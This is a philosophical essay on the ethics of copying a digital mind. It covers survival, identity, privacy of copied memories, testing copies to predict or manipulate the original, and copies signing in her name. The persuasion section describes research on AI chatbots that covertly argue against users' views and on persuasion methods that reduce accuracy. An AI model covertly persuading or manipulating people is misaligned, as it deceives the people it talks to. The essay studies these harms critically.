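Some philosophers think that having a second continuer threatens survival itself. Peter Unger regrets the "loss of focus" that division causes. Before division, a person's plans and attachments all concern one future life. Afterwards they apply equally to two lives, neither of which is the single continuation the person had planned for.

Unger's wider view makes this a weaker objection to copying than to division. Unger (1990), in *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, holds that other philosophers have "vastly" underrated the importance of physical continuity to survival. Parfit takes Unger to believe that what matters is the survival of enough of one's brain. If survival depends on physical continuity, Mara's life still has one continuation, because the copy, unlike the people in Parfit's division, shares none of the original's hardware. Minds that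 travel by sending their state between machines may find this view hard to accept, since it implies that they might not survive the trip. Mara's plans could still lose their focus in practice if the intruder released the copy and both women pursued them.

Savage gives a different reason for holding that only a single continuer can preserve what matters in survival. He begins with a machine that supplies any experiences a person wants. Someone who enters it keeps their memories and character, but many people recoil from the idea as they would from death. Savage infers that survival also requires a continuing path through a shared world. A later person continues that path only if she could have had all the earlier person's permanent relations to the world, such as being a father's second-born child or the sole author of a paper. One successor could meet this condition, but two could not, because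 they can't both be the sole author. At best they could share the credit, something like co-authors.

Suppose Mara once wrote a paper alone. If she goes on living after the theft, she is still its sole author, and only the copy fails Savage's test. The theory is a problem for her only if she and the copy count as equal products of a division. In that case, somebody could deprive her of what matters in survival by running a file on a distant machine. That is as hard to believe as the idea that running the file could end her existence.

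Savage's example also depends partly on how other people treat an author, since it includes taking full credit and being the paper's only named author. Savage distinguishes what matters in survival from what makes life worth living, and puts having a particular career in the second group. Sole credit seems to belong there too, so losing it could be a serious setback without being anything like death.

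### Being known as one person

Mara has a distinct social identity as long as other people recognize her as one person, credit her for what she has done and remember her for it. She could lose this without losing her uniqueness, or the reverse. A secret copy on an isolated machine ends her uniqueness but doesn't affect her social identity, though it could if it were released. A chatbot that fools her colleagues can damage her social identity, but she remains unique because it doesn't duplicate her mind.

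Suppose Mara is known for a contract clause she devised ten years ago. The released copy remembers devising it, gives a lecture about it and accepts the applause in good faith. One client then congratulates Mara on the copy's lecture, and another asks whether she is the real one. She now has to explain who she is before many ordinary conversations. If the copy becomes notorious, people may remember her for what it did, even if it never pretends to act for her.

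An official might try to help by registering the two as Mara 1 and Mara 2. Kahane thinks numbering people treats distinct individuals as mere items in a series, although it would suit the Identicals well enough. The two Maras are close to being Identicals on the first day but much less so after ten years, when the numbers might seem insulting.

A crowd of copies would also make it harder to form new relationships. Kahane discusses a case from Bernard Williams in which someone prints many people from one prototype. Williams thought that anyone who loved one of these people would be glad to see them become different from one another, because it would then be clearer which one they loved. Kahane adds that you couldn't really choose a friend from a crowd of Identicals, only pick one as you might pick a tin from a shelf. Mara's old friends at least share a history with her, though that may not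 help her spouse decide what to do when the copy comes home.

### How people react to imitations of themselves

Researchers cannot yet study people who have full copies, but they have studied reactions to cruder imitations. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani et al., 2025) reports interviews with 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. Fourteen of them discussed eight imagined uses for an AI clone built from their data, such as having it turn down invitations. Six of the fourteen each recruited three friends, who could chat with a GPT-4 imitation of the person they knew, and the six later reviewed what had happened. Participants thought clones could be convenient and comforting but could also make them seem less authentic. They tended to behave more like their clones to avoid discrepancies.

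If a full copy had the same effect, Mara might adjust her opinions to match those of a copy she had never agreed to. However, the study's sample was small, most of the uses were hypothetical, and the clones were meant to serve the people they imitated.

Other experiments suggest both curiosity and dislike. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), people talked to chatbots modelled on themselves in a scenario involving mild mental health concerns. They said the novelty of the idea fascinated them, but some found it hard to judge from text alone whether the clone was authentic. Their fascination with something new is weak evidence of how people would feel after living with a clone for years.

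In *I don't like my avatar*, Liu, Haque and Yumak (2025) tested animated doubles on 22 university students and staff, recruited in 11 pairs who already knew each other. Each participant judged realistic and cartoon versions of themselves, their partner and a stranger. They recognized their own doubles but consistently disliked them, especially the realistic ones, and were more forgiving of other people's. This may be because people know their own faces well enough to notice small mistakes. A full copy wouldn't contain such mistakes, so we can't infer from the experiment whether Mara would find hers more or less unpleasant than the participants found theirs.

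### A double that nobody copied

Suppose that engineers who have never heard of Mara train an artificial mind from scratch and, by coincidence, it has her character and seems to remember her life. Mara loses exactly as much distinctiveness as she would if an intruder had copied her, and her clients may be just as confused. But the engineers took nothing from her and couldn't have foreseen the resemblance, and the new mind didn't choose to be like her. None of them has wronged her. So Mara has no right to uniqueness that others violate merely by creating a similar mind.

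This doesn't excuse the intruder. An arsonist is to blame for burning a barn even if lightning could have destroyed it just as thoroughly. The intruder used Mara's state and decided for her that another person with her memories would exist. If she has rights over these things, he wronged her, and any resulting loss of distinctness makes the wrong worse. On the view that wrongs require harm, her complaint about lost uniqueness is slight if he makes one secret copy and much stronger if he releases a thousand copies in her town.

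Suppose the original spends 2,000 on telling clients that there are now two of her. She can demand the money from an intruder who stole a copy of her, but not from engineers who duplicated her by accident. Neither copy owes her compensation for existing. She can reasonably ask either one to help people tell them apart, perhaps by agreeing on different professional names, though it isn't obvious whether she or the copy should have to change.

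Other people can also wrong Mara once they know about the copy. Kahane thinks we can wrong people by treating them in ways that ignore their individuality. If a tribunal refused to hear Mara because it had already heard the copy, it would deny her a hearing of her own. It would wrong her in the same way if her double had come about by chance.

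## Exposure of private memories and thoughts

A stolen copy is a much more reliable source of information about Mara than the double that engineers made by accident, because the copy's memories came from her. The double would seem to remember her life, but nobody who questioned it would have any reason to believe what it said about her. Suppose Mara was once addicted to gambling. She lost most of a year's income, recovered before she met her spouse, and has never mentioned it to anyone. She also knows that her friend Eve has been in prison, which Eve told her only after Mara promised not to repeat it.

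An intruder with Mara's file could leave it unread, have software search it, or run it and question the copy. The copy might also volunteer information. Philosophers disagree about which of these events would make Mara lose her privacy.

### Control, access and Thomson's alternative

On control theories, people lose privacy when they can no longer decide who has access to their personal information. On access theories, they lose it only when someone actually learns something. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, turn both into definitions of when someone violates a right to privacy. Applied to Mara, they are:

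- **Control account:** someone violates Mara's right if and only if she involuntarily loses negative control over access to personal information about her, because of an action for which someone else is responsible.
- **Access account:** the same condition must hold, and someone must also access the information.

Negative control is the ability to stop someone who tries to get the information. The clause about responsibility deals with accidents. If the wind blows a diary open and a passer-by can't help reading a line while picking it up, he has not violated the owner's right on either account.

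Macnish (2016) defends the access theory of privacy in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*. He imagines leaving his diary in a café. Half an hour later, a stranger has it but hasn't opened it. Macnish had no control over the diary during that time, but he thinks his privacy is intact.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that the right to privacy consists of parts of other rights, mainly rights over property and over one's own person, according to Pomona College's course notes *Thomson on privacy*. These rights forbid certain ways of discovering facts, such as spying through walls with an X-ray device or torturing someone. A promise of secrecy can also forbid certain uses of a fact. T. M. Scanlon replied that privacy needn't follow ownership. In an example from Pomona College's *Scanlon on privacy*, a guest with a borrowed picture in a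 hotel room has the same right to keep others from seeing it as he would if he owned the picture and were at home. Scanlon's view suits Mara better, because she may rent the machine she runs on and her right over her own state can't amount to ownership.

### The file that nobody opens

To an access theorist, Mara still has her privacy if the intruder never opens the file. Macnish adds that losing control of information can harm people in other ways. In one version of the café story, the stranger hasn't read the diary but guesses from the owner's face that it contains something damaging, and demands £100,000. Macnish thinks this is worse for the owner than if the stranger had read the diary and done nothing more. Mara's intruder could try the same bluff even if he couldn't read the file.

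Macnish also explains why the risk to Mara is serious. Before the theft, she decides whether to reveal her past, and any gain or loss is hers. The theft lets the intruder make that decision, and if he sells her story, he keeps the money even though she is the one who loses clients.

A control theorist's verdict depends on what counts as losing control. Thomson objected that a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls takes away your control over who can look at you, but doesn't violate your right to privacy until he points it at your house. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answer that you lose negative control only when somebody tries to get the information. They judge that a man who taps his neighbour's telephone clearly violates the neighbour's right to privacy, even if the neighbour is away for months and there are no calls to hear. On their account, an intelligence agency that stores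 people's data without looking at it also violates this right, and presumably so does Mara's intruder.

The telephone tap seems wrong, but it is hard to say what privacy the neighbour has lost if nobody has listened. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, distinguishes losing privacy from having someone violate it, and reports that some philosophers think a violation can occur without a loss. The stolen file seems to be such a case. The intruder wrongs Mara by taking it, because he uses her mind without her consent. But nobody else knows about the gambling yet, so he has created only a risk of exposure.

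Calo's *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* divides privacy harms into two kinds. A subjective harm is the unwelcome feeling of being observed. An objective harm occurs when someone uses information against the person it concerns, in a way she didn't expect or couldn't refuse. On this view, someone who is merely at risk of either has not yet suffered a privacy harm. The unread file does Mara no objective harm, and it does her subjective harm only if she hears about the theft. But her distress is a poor guide to what the intruder did, because she would feel just as exposed if a security company mistakenly warned her of a theft that never happened.

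### Software that searches the file

Now suppose the intruder's program searches the file for signs of addiction and sends a score to an insurer, whose software raises Mara's premium by 600. No person sees the score. Macnish leaves open whether access by an automated system counts as a violation of privacy. Calo thinks harm doesn't require a human reader. In one of Calo's examples, the police ask a psychologist for her session notes and promise that no officer will look at them. Instead, a computer will scan the notes and ticket any patient who mentions smoking marijuana. Those patients would have good reason to object, and so does Mara, who pays 600 more because someone used her memories against her.

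An access theorist could account for this by saying that a program learns something when it can act on the result as a reader would. If the program deletes its results and they have no further effect, the search exposes Mara no more than the unread file did. The search still wrongs her, because it uses the contents of her mind for someone else's purpose.

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to check private computers for crimes against digital minds. They suggest a digital inspector that would have full access and would certainly understand what it read. It would report whether a crime was taking place, then discard its memories of the inspection to keep legitimately private information from leaking, so it could not later tell anyone about Mara's past. Its source code might be public, so that everyone could verify how it worked.

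A search can be an intrusion even if the searcher forgets what it found. The philosopher Adam Moore, whom Mainz and Uhrenfeldt quote, imagines someone with no short-term memory who looks into a safe with an X-ray device and instantly forgets what he sees. Moore thinks this person still violates the owner's right to control access. An access theorist can largely agree, since the inspector knows about the gambling while it is reading. An inspection therefore needs a justification, and finding digital minds that somebody is torturing may well be one. The intruder can't claim the same excuse by programming his own searcher to forget, because a searcher that reports Mara's history of gambling and forgets the rest still reveals the one thing she wanted to hide.

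Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could violate privacy "merely by thinking", for example by inferring people's inner thoughts or by working out from ordinary photographs what they look like naked. This problem is harder because the AI needs no stolen file. If an AI deduced Mara's addiction from remarks she had made at parties, an access theorist could say that it had learned her secret. On Thomson's view it seems to have violated no right, since it used only what Mara had shown people. A control theorist has to decide whether she ever controlled the conclusions other people drew. Munch argues that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for a right to privacy should, to be consistent, object to some inferences as well. That seems right for an AI that sets out to uncover what someone is hiding, though it can't apply to every shrewd guess by a friend.

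### A copy that remembers, and a copier who asks

When the intruder runs the file, a second mind knows about the gambling. It is unclear whether Mara can lose privacy to someone who remembers her secret as its own. Munch describes a view on which a person has privacy about a fact in relation to someone else only while that other person has no justified belief about it. By that test, Mara has no privacy from the copy about anything she remembered on the night of the theft. If they met, she couldn't hide what she had really thought of her spouse's wedding speech. But she would know the same things about the copy, and neither would know what the other had thought since the theft.

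On either of Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's accounts, the copy hasn't violated Mara's right merely by waking up with her memories, because it did nothing to acquire them. Nor has anyone else learned anything yet. Running the file may wrong Mara in another way, by creating a person with her memories against her will. It also increases the risk of exposure, because the intruder can now ask the copy about her memories without understanding how the file stores them.

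If the intruder asks and the copy tells him, Mara has lost her privacy under both theories. The theories differ if the copy refuses. The intruder has learned nothing, but a control theorist can say that Mara has still lost control, because the copy's loyalty stopped him rather than any decision of hers. He might also hear the truth and not believe it. Munch quotes an example from the philosopher Don Fallis in which Cliff tells Sam that Norm has a tattoo on his buttocks, and Sam can't believe that somebody like Norm would have one. Fallis thinks Norm seems to have lost privacy anyway. If so, Mara's reputation for prudence wouldn't fully protect her.

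On Thomson's view, threats and torture violate a person's right over her own person, so an intruder who threatens the copy violates the copy's right, not Mara's. Mara's own complaint therefore has to rest on how the intruder got the file. If he charms the copy into talking freely, he may violate no new right. The Pomona notes assume that Thomson would also forbid people to use information that they obtained by violating someone's rights. Mara needs that rule because otherwise the intruder could wrong her once, by stealing the file, and then exploit it for years without wronging her again. Under the rule, he also wrongs her when he questions the copy, and again if he uses the answers.

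### Whether the copy may tell Mara's secret

Suppose the copy gets free and begins a new life. It is afraid of gambling again and wants to tell a doctor, and perhaps a new partner, about the addiction. It has a strong case for doing so. It remembers the losses and the recovery as its own, and any relapse will be its own too. It did nothing to discover Mara's secret and never promised her anything. Before the copying there was one woman, who had resolved to tell nobody, and people may change their minds about such resolutions. Thomson also thought that people have no right against gossip, as long as the gossips learned the facts without violating a right and aren't betraying a confidence.

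But acquiring a fact innocently doesn't settle what a person may do with it. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say in a note that putting a forgotten diary on the internet would violate the writer's right, even if finding it did not. Mara could add that the copy has its memories only because of a theft, and that even an innocent buyer of a stolen bicycle has to give it back. That comparison fails because returning a bicycle doesn't change who the buyer is, whereas the copy would have to give up part of its mind. The diary is a better comparison, but it isn't about the person who finds it, whereas the copy remembers the events as its own past.

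Two people who share a secret are a closer match, though it matters how they came to share it. In the 1960s, the English High Court stopped the Duke of Argyll from publishing what his former wife had confided to him during their marriage, which he knew because she had trusted him. The situation is different for two brothers who grew up with a violent father, if one has never told anybody and the other wants to write about it. Most people would let the second brother describe his own childhood but expect him to say as little as he could about the first. Mara's copy is more like the brother who wants to write than like the Duke, because Mara never confided in it and it remembers the gambling as something it did.

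The brother can leave his own brother out of his story, but the copy can't say "I gambled" to someone who knows whose copy it is without revealing that Mara did too. So it matters a great deal whom the copy tells. If it tells a support group that knows it by another name, nobody learns anything about Mara, but if it tells her clients, they learn that she gambled. If it sells the story to a newspaper for 30,000, it uses the information against her in Calo's sense, and she is harmed for its gain. The copy may badly need the money because it started with nothing, but the intruder put it in that position.

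Mara would be worse off if she and her copy could each veto what the other says about their shared past. She might want that power over the copy, but the memories are equally its own, so it could demand the same power over her. She would then need its permission to tell her own spouse about the gambling, and if there were a thousand copies, she would need permission from all of them. A thief could take away her freedom to talk about her life by running a copy of her.

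A narrower arrangement could draw on Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related digital minds might share some rights and responsibilities, for example in a common reputation. Each woman could confide in whomever she liked, but neither could publish a damaging story about their past that identified the other unless both agreed. If the copy had become an accountant under a name that people associated with Mara's, Mara too would have to consult the copy before publishing a memoir about her gambling.

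There should be exceptions, because Mara can't reasonably expect a copy to remain a prisoner to protect her privacy. A captive copy may have to convince the police, or Mara's spouse, that it really is a copy of her, and the quickest way may be to mention something only she could know. It should choose the least embarrassing fact that will convince them.

The original may ask the copy to keep quiet or pay it to promise silence, which would give her a claim she didn't have before. A court could also forbid the copy to publish particular facts. She may not have a technician remove the memories without the copy's consent, since that would be a far more serious intrusion than the one she fears. Having the copy stopped would be even less acceptable. The copy might agree to forget, but that would be unwise if remembering the gambling addiction keeps it away from casinos.

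### Secrets that other people told Mara

Eve's position is simpler than Mara's. Eve told one person, Mara, about her time in prison, and once Mara's copy runs, two people know. An access theorist can say that Eve has lost privacy even if it is uncertain whether Mara has. The copy can't defend telling Eve's story by claiming the story as its own, because it remembers only hearing it and promising to keep it secret.

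The copy might object that Mara made that promise and it did not. If the copy has as good a claim as Mara to be the woman who promised, the objection fails. If it is a new person, it still knows that Eve spoke only on condition of secrecy, and it would be strange if a thief could cancel that condition by copying Mara. The same applies to what Mara's clients told her as their lawyer. So the copy may tell a doctor about its own gambling, but it needs Eve's permission to mention her prison sentence merely to make conversation, and Mara can't give that permission for her. If Eve tells Mara that the matter no longer needs to be secret, the copy should ask whether Eve meant both of them, since she may trust only one of them.

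The theft doesn't mean that Mara broke her promise, unless she was careless about security. But once she knows of it, she probably ought to warn Eve. The warning will cause what Calo calls a subjective harm, as notices about data breaches do. Calo still defends such notices, partly because they give vulnerable people some power to protect themselves. Eve, for example, might prefer to tell her employer about the prison sentence before somebody else does. If the intruder could prove that he had deleted the file unopened, the warning would worry Eve without giving her anything useful to do, and the case for telling her would be much weaker.

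## Copies used to predict or manipulate the original

Someone with no interest in Mara's secrets may still want to use a copy of her to predict what she will do. Suppose a client wants to hire her for the lowest fee she'd accept. She may not know that figure herself, so he might not find it by searching her memories, but he could make offers to the copy and see which ones it accepts. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies of a digital mind would let people experiment to find its psychological weaknesses and perfect ways of attacking them. They could then use those attacks on every mind of the same origin, including the original.

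### Testing offers on a copy

A client who offends Mara with an offer of 500 can't take it back, because she will remember it when he offers 700. If he has her state file, he can test his offers on a copy of her first. He runs the file, lets the copy believe the meeting is real, makes an offer and notes the reply. Then he restores the copy to its state before the meeting, so that it remembers nothing, and tries something else. Whatever the tests do to the copy, he ends up with an approach that he has good reason to think will work on Mara.

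Someone with a copy needs few trials to find a single number, such as the copy's minimum fee. Suppose he knows only that the minimum is between 0 and 1,000. If the copy refuses 500, the minimum is higher. If it then accepts 750, the minimum is no more than 750. Each trial halves the range, so after ten he knows the figure to within 1. Finding the best wording or time of day by the same method takes longer because there are more possibilities.

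The results become less accurate over time because Mara keeps changing while the restored copy does not. If she wins a large contract the following week, she may no longer want the job at a price the copy would accept. Other facts about her last longer, so a year-old file might be useless for predicting her fee but still show that she gives in when people seem disappointed with her.

Even a fresh copy can't perfectly predict an original who is inconsistent. In *Identity from the Outside*, a framework for thinking about AI imitations of people, Brunet (2026) suggests that over long periods we should ask whether a clone has the same range of likely responses as the person, much as a forecaster can describe next year's climate but not its weather. Knowing that range is still useful to a client who wants to predict or manipulate the original.

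### What the client gains

Suppose Mara would accept 600 for a job and the client would pay up to 1,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle, at 800, as human negotiators often do. In *LLM Rationalis* (2025), a comparison of human and AI negotiators, the humans consistently settled at the midpoint of the bargaining range, which was $230,000 in a sale where the seller's minimum was $225,000.

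Now suppose the client has tested Mara's copy. He offers 610, without threatening her or claiming that he can't pay more, and she accepts, as the copy did. She is 10 better off than if she had turned the job down, but 190 worse off than if he had bargained without the copy.

An old file gives him less of an advantage. Suppose he estimates from it that Mara now has a 60 per cent chance of accepting 610 and a 95 per cent chance of accepting 700, and that a refusal would end the talks. His expected profit is 0.6 × 390 = 234 if he offers 610 and 0.95 × 300 = 285 if he offers 700. He does better by offering 700, so she loses 100 instead of 190.

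Knowing what the other side wants doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. They understood it but often just accommodated those priorities. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. Mara's client has an easier task, since he is bargaining only over price. He also needs less skill, because he can find out by trial and error which offers work.

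Testing might not pay for itself with only one victim. If the tests cost 5,000 and save the client 190 on a single job, he loses money. But if 200 minds with the same origin as Mara are selling their services and haven't diverged much, the same results could save him 38,000.

### Guessing, spying and manipulating

By the counterfactual formula, the client's use of the copy harms Mara by 190. But another client might notice that she has had a quiet month, guess that she'd accept 610, and cost her the same amount by offering it. He has only drawn a conclusion from what she let him see, as she might have done with him. He doesn't seem to have wronged her, so neither the low offer nor the size of her loss is enough to make the first client's conduct wrong.

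The first client is more like someone who breaks into Mara's office and finds her minimum fee written on a notepad. If she has a right over who may use her mind, he violates it by testing a copy made without her consent. If people may not use information they got by violating someone's rights, he wrongs her again when he makes the offer. He may also learn more from the tests than he would from the notepad, including facts about her that she doesn't know and so can't guard. She might write down 700 and sincerely mean to hold out for it, but the tests could show that she gives in at 610 late on a Friday.

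Suppose instead that a consultant runs the tests and advises the client to offer 610. If the client has no reason to suspect how the consultant got that figure, Mara's complaint is against the consultant. Once the client finds out, he would have trouble justifying keeping the 190, the amount Mara lost.

Manipulation is a different wrong. Roughly, a person manipulates someone when he gets her to act by exploiting a weakness in her judgement instead of giving her reasons she can assess. The offer of 610 isn't manipulative, because Mara can weigh it and turn it down. But suppose the tests show that the copy will work for 450 if the client first brings up a humiliating mistake from its first job. The client then does the same to Mara, and she agrees because she is too ashamed to think clearly. She earns 150 less than the job is worth to her and would have been better off never meeting him.

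Suppose Mara's copy is free, needs money and lets a researcher test it for a fee. The copy is entitled to do this with its own mind, although the results also describe Mara's. A client who buys the results and offers her 610 hasn't spied on her, but if he uses them to shame her into accepting 450, he manipulates her. An old colleague who exploited the same weakness would also manipulate her, even if he had learnt of it honestly.

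Testing a stolen copy could also benefit Mara. An insurer might use one to find the words most likely to persuade her to see a doctor, and the visit might save her life. In that case, she can object to the copying only if copying without consent is wrong in itself. Whether the insurer also manipulated her depends on whether the words explained the risk clearly and left the decision to her, or worked by making her panic.

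Some predictions made from copies would not wrong anyone. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed environment where two emulations each place a short-lived copy. One copy tells the other something too sensitive to share outside, and only a single yes or no leaves the safe. This lets one emulation prove to another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". Like Mara's client, the emulations use a copy to learn what its original would think, but both originals have agreed to the test and know how much it will reveal.

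### How well imitations predict people

So far, researchers have tested only partial imitations of people, usually by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. According to Brunet, they originally reported that models given the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In the study's revised version, a model given both the interviews and other survey answers got 72.8 per cent of the answers right, while the people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. A model given only demographic facts, such as age and race, got 60.4 per cent right, about the same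 as always choosing the most common answer.

The participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. The interviews and surveys didn't help here, and the models predicted individual choices no better than someone guessing the average choice for everybody. This would discourage Mara's client, because his problem is more like the games than the survey.

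Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their imitations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the imitations scored 0.748 for accuracy, while a model with no personal information scored 0.734. The average correlation between the imitations' answers and the people's own was about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model can achieve high accuracy by predicting what most people say, but this correlation measures how well it tells people apart. The client needs a model that can tell people apart, since he wants to know how Mara's minimum differs from other lawyers'.

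*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports better results from imitations built from an existing household survey, with no special interviews. The best reached 78.8 per cent accuracy, and the highest correlation was 0.59. But Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, found it hard to predict whether people would buy a product at a stated price, which is closer to what Mara's client wants to know. They tested a model on 30 people and 20 products it had not encountered. With a person's full survey record, it was right 56 or 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Giving it only the evidence about how carefully people spend and how much they like unusual brands raised this to 62 or 63 per cent. When asked twice, the people gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time.

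These imitations depend on what people reported about themselves, which may leave out the pride or tiredness that decides a negotiation. A full copy would have both and, if restored to the right moment, might predict Mara better than her own answers from two weeks earlier, because she would have had less time to change.

### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

Early studies of personalized persuasion had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages matched to people's psychological traits could shift their attitudes, while *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage from tailoring political messages.

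In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate either a person or the AI model GPT-4. Some opponents were given facts about the participant, such as age, gender and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a person without these facts. The researchers also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them, but they withdrew that conclusion in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The estimated advantage of 48.7 per cent was not statistically significant.

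Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a small effect in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Using personal information increased the average shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

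Tailoring can also make an argument less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice about a fictional flood barrier and then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant was less persuasive when it explained its arguments through the person's job or hobbies, perhaps because it announced that it was doing so. A warm tone also made it less persuasive, though combining the two largely removed the disadvantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals tailored to people's age, gender, politics and religiosity in two experiments with about 650 participants each. Tailoring helped in the second experiment but not in the first, where appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse. This suggests that a client who relies on an outdated file could do worse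 than one with no file.

A persuader also needs an opportunity to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The subject never came up for 40 per cent of those given the covert chatbot. The experiment didn't test the use of personal information, but it suggests that knowing which argument would sway Mara is of little use to a stranger who never gets to discuss the matter with her, though a client negotiating her fee would have that chance.

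Most of these studies tailored messages to a type of person without trying them out first, but Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method closer to experimenting on a copy. A model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for openly available models but only about 0.63 for models that large companies had already refined. A copy could be a much better guide than the second model, which had learnt mainly how people in general respond, because it would show how Mara herself responds, though nobody knows how much better it would be.

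Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A client who keeps whichever pitch the copy agrees to could end up telling Mara falsehoods without meaning to deceive her.

### Suspecting a test

If tests like these become common, digital minds will learn to expect them. Hanson's emulations agree to occasionally enter simulations that they can't distinguish from reality once inside. They therefore suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens, and Hanson thinks this makes them especially loyal and reliable in such situations. This is useful to their employers, but an emulation that can never be sure it is unobserved may behave well partly out of caution. Unlike Mara, Hanson's emulations have at least agreed to the arrangement.

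Suppose the client runs ten tests, each on a separate copy of Mara, and each test feels exactly like the real meeting. Eleven minds then hear an offer, and only one of them is Mara. If she knew about the tests and thought she was equally likely to be any of the eleven, she would wrongly conclude that she was probably a copy, and nothing in the meeting would show her the mistake.

The same doubt could spoil moments unrelated to business. If her spouse tells her about a frightening diagnosis, she may wonder whether someone has staged the conversation to see how she reacts. Even a brief hesitation could hurt her spouse. If she mistakes a real fire alarm for a test, she could be in danger.

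Mara could try to make tests less useful by resolving never to work for less than 750. If someone copies her after that, the copy will refuse 610 in every test, and the client will have to offer 750. She loses 50 instead of 190. This works only if she would keep the resolution, because the tests would also reveal whether she would break it.

The resolution also requires Mara to turn away honest clients who can't pay more than 700. Without it, she would normally settle with them at about 650, which is 50 more than her minimum. If one client in ten has a copy of her and three in ten are honest clients with this limit, the resolution gains her 0.1 × 140 = 14 per client on average and costs her 0.3 × 50 = 15, so she would do slightly better without it.

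She might instead have someone else negotiate for her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could use "guardian AIs" when dealing with extremely persuasive systems. A guardian that set its own minimum after the theft would be harder to predict from her file, and it wouldn't be ashamed of her old mistakes. At 40 a job, it would cost her much less than the 190 she lost to the client, but she would have to pay for it even when dealing with clients who had never copied anyone.

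## Copies that speak and sign in the original's name

The client who tested his offers on a copy still needed Mara herself to agree. Someone with her state file could instead have a copy agree in her name. What the copy believes about itself then partly determines who has done wrong and who should be liable for the results.

In an impersonation, the copier has the copy pose as Mara. The copy may cooperate for a share of the money or because the copier threatens to delete it. A good-faith copy believes that it is Mara, as the released copy did when it went to the bank, and it means every promise it signs. An open copy knows it is a copy and tells people so. A copy can move from one category to another. For example, a good-faith copy becomes an impersonator if it discovers the truth and goes on using Mara's name.

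### Why ordinary checks fail

Banks usually check people's identity by testing what they know or how they behave. The copy knows Mara's passwords and the name of her first teacher, and it signs documents exactly as she does. If a friend asked about an old holiday, the copy would answer correctly and probably make the same joke Mara usually makes. A copy that sincerely believes it is Mara would pass even a perfect lie detector test.

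Questions about events since the theft work better. If Mara's spouse asks what the two of them did on Tuesday, the copy won't know. But people ask such questions only if they suspect a copy exists, and the test can also count against Mara. A client who met the copy last week may ask her about that meeting, and she will seem to be the impostor.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that AI agents prove their authority with secure digital keys. A bank would check that an agent's key was valid and covered the transaction, but not whether this was the same agent as yesterday. That is sensible if whoever holds the key is supposed to have its powers. But if Mara has memorized her key, a thief who copies her mind gets the key too, and a valid signature then shows only that either she or the copy signed.

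Evidence that distinguishes Mara from her copy has to come from outside both minds. One possibility is a log of every time someone reads Mara's state or starts a mind from it. Since a thief might evade or falsify the log, the bank should also ask for a continuous record of where Mara has been running. Her record goes back years, but the copy's begins on the day the intruder started it.

A public register could hold such records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that would link each AI agent to an identified legal person. It argues that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. A register for digital minds would have to link each name to a particular running process. A registration number alone would be no better than a password, because the copy would remember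 it too.

### A contract the copy signs

Suppose a good-faith copy orders a year's access to a legal database for 60,000 and signs as Mara. The supplier, who has dealt with Mara for years, spends 20,000 adapting the database to her practice and then bills her.

The supplier might argue that the copy acted as Mara's agent, someone with the power to make contracts for another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American law, distinguish two kinds of authority. An agent has the first kind, actual authority, if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to act. Mara has conveyed nothing to the copy, and a good-faith copy believes it is Mara, so it doesn't think it is acting for somebody else. It may know her wishes better than any employee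 could, but that knowledge doesn't give it the power to sign for her.

Apparent authority can bind a principal who never gave permission if the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent with a senior title, a business card and a purchase order with her name on it. A seller may rely on these signs even if the company never authorized the purchase.

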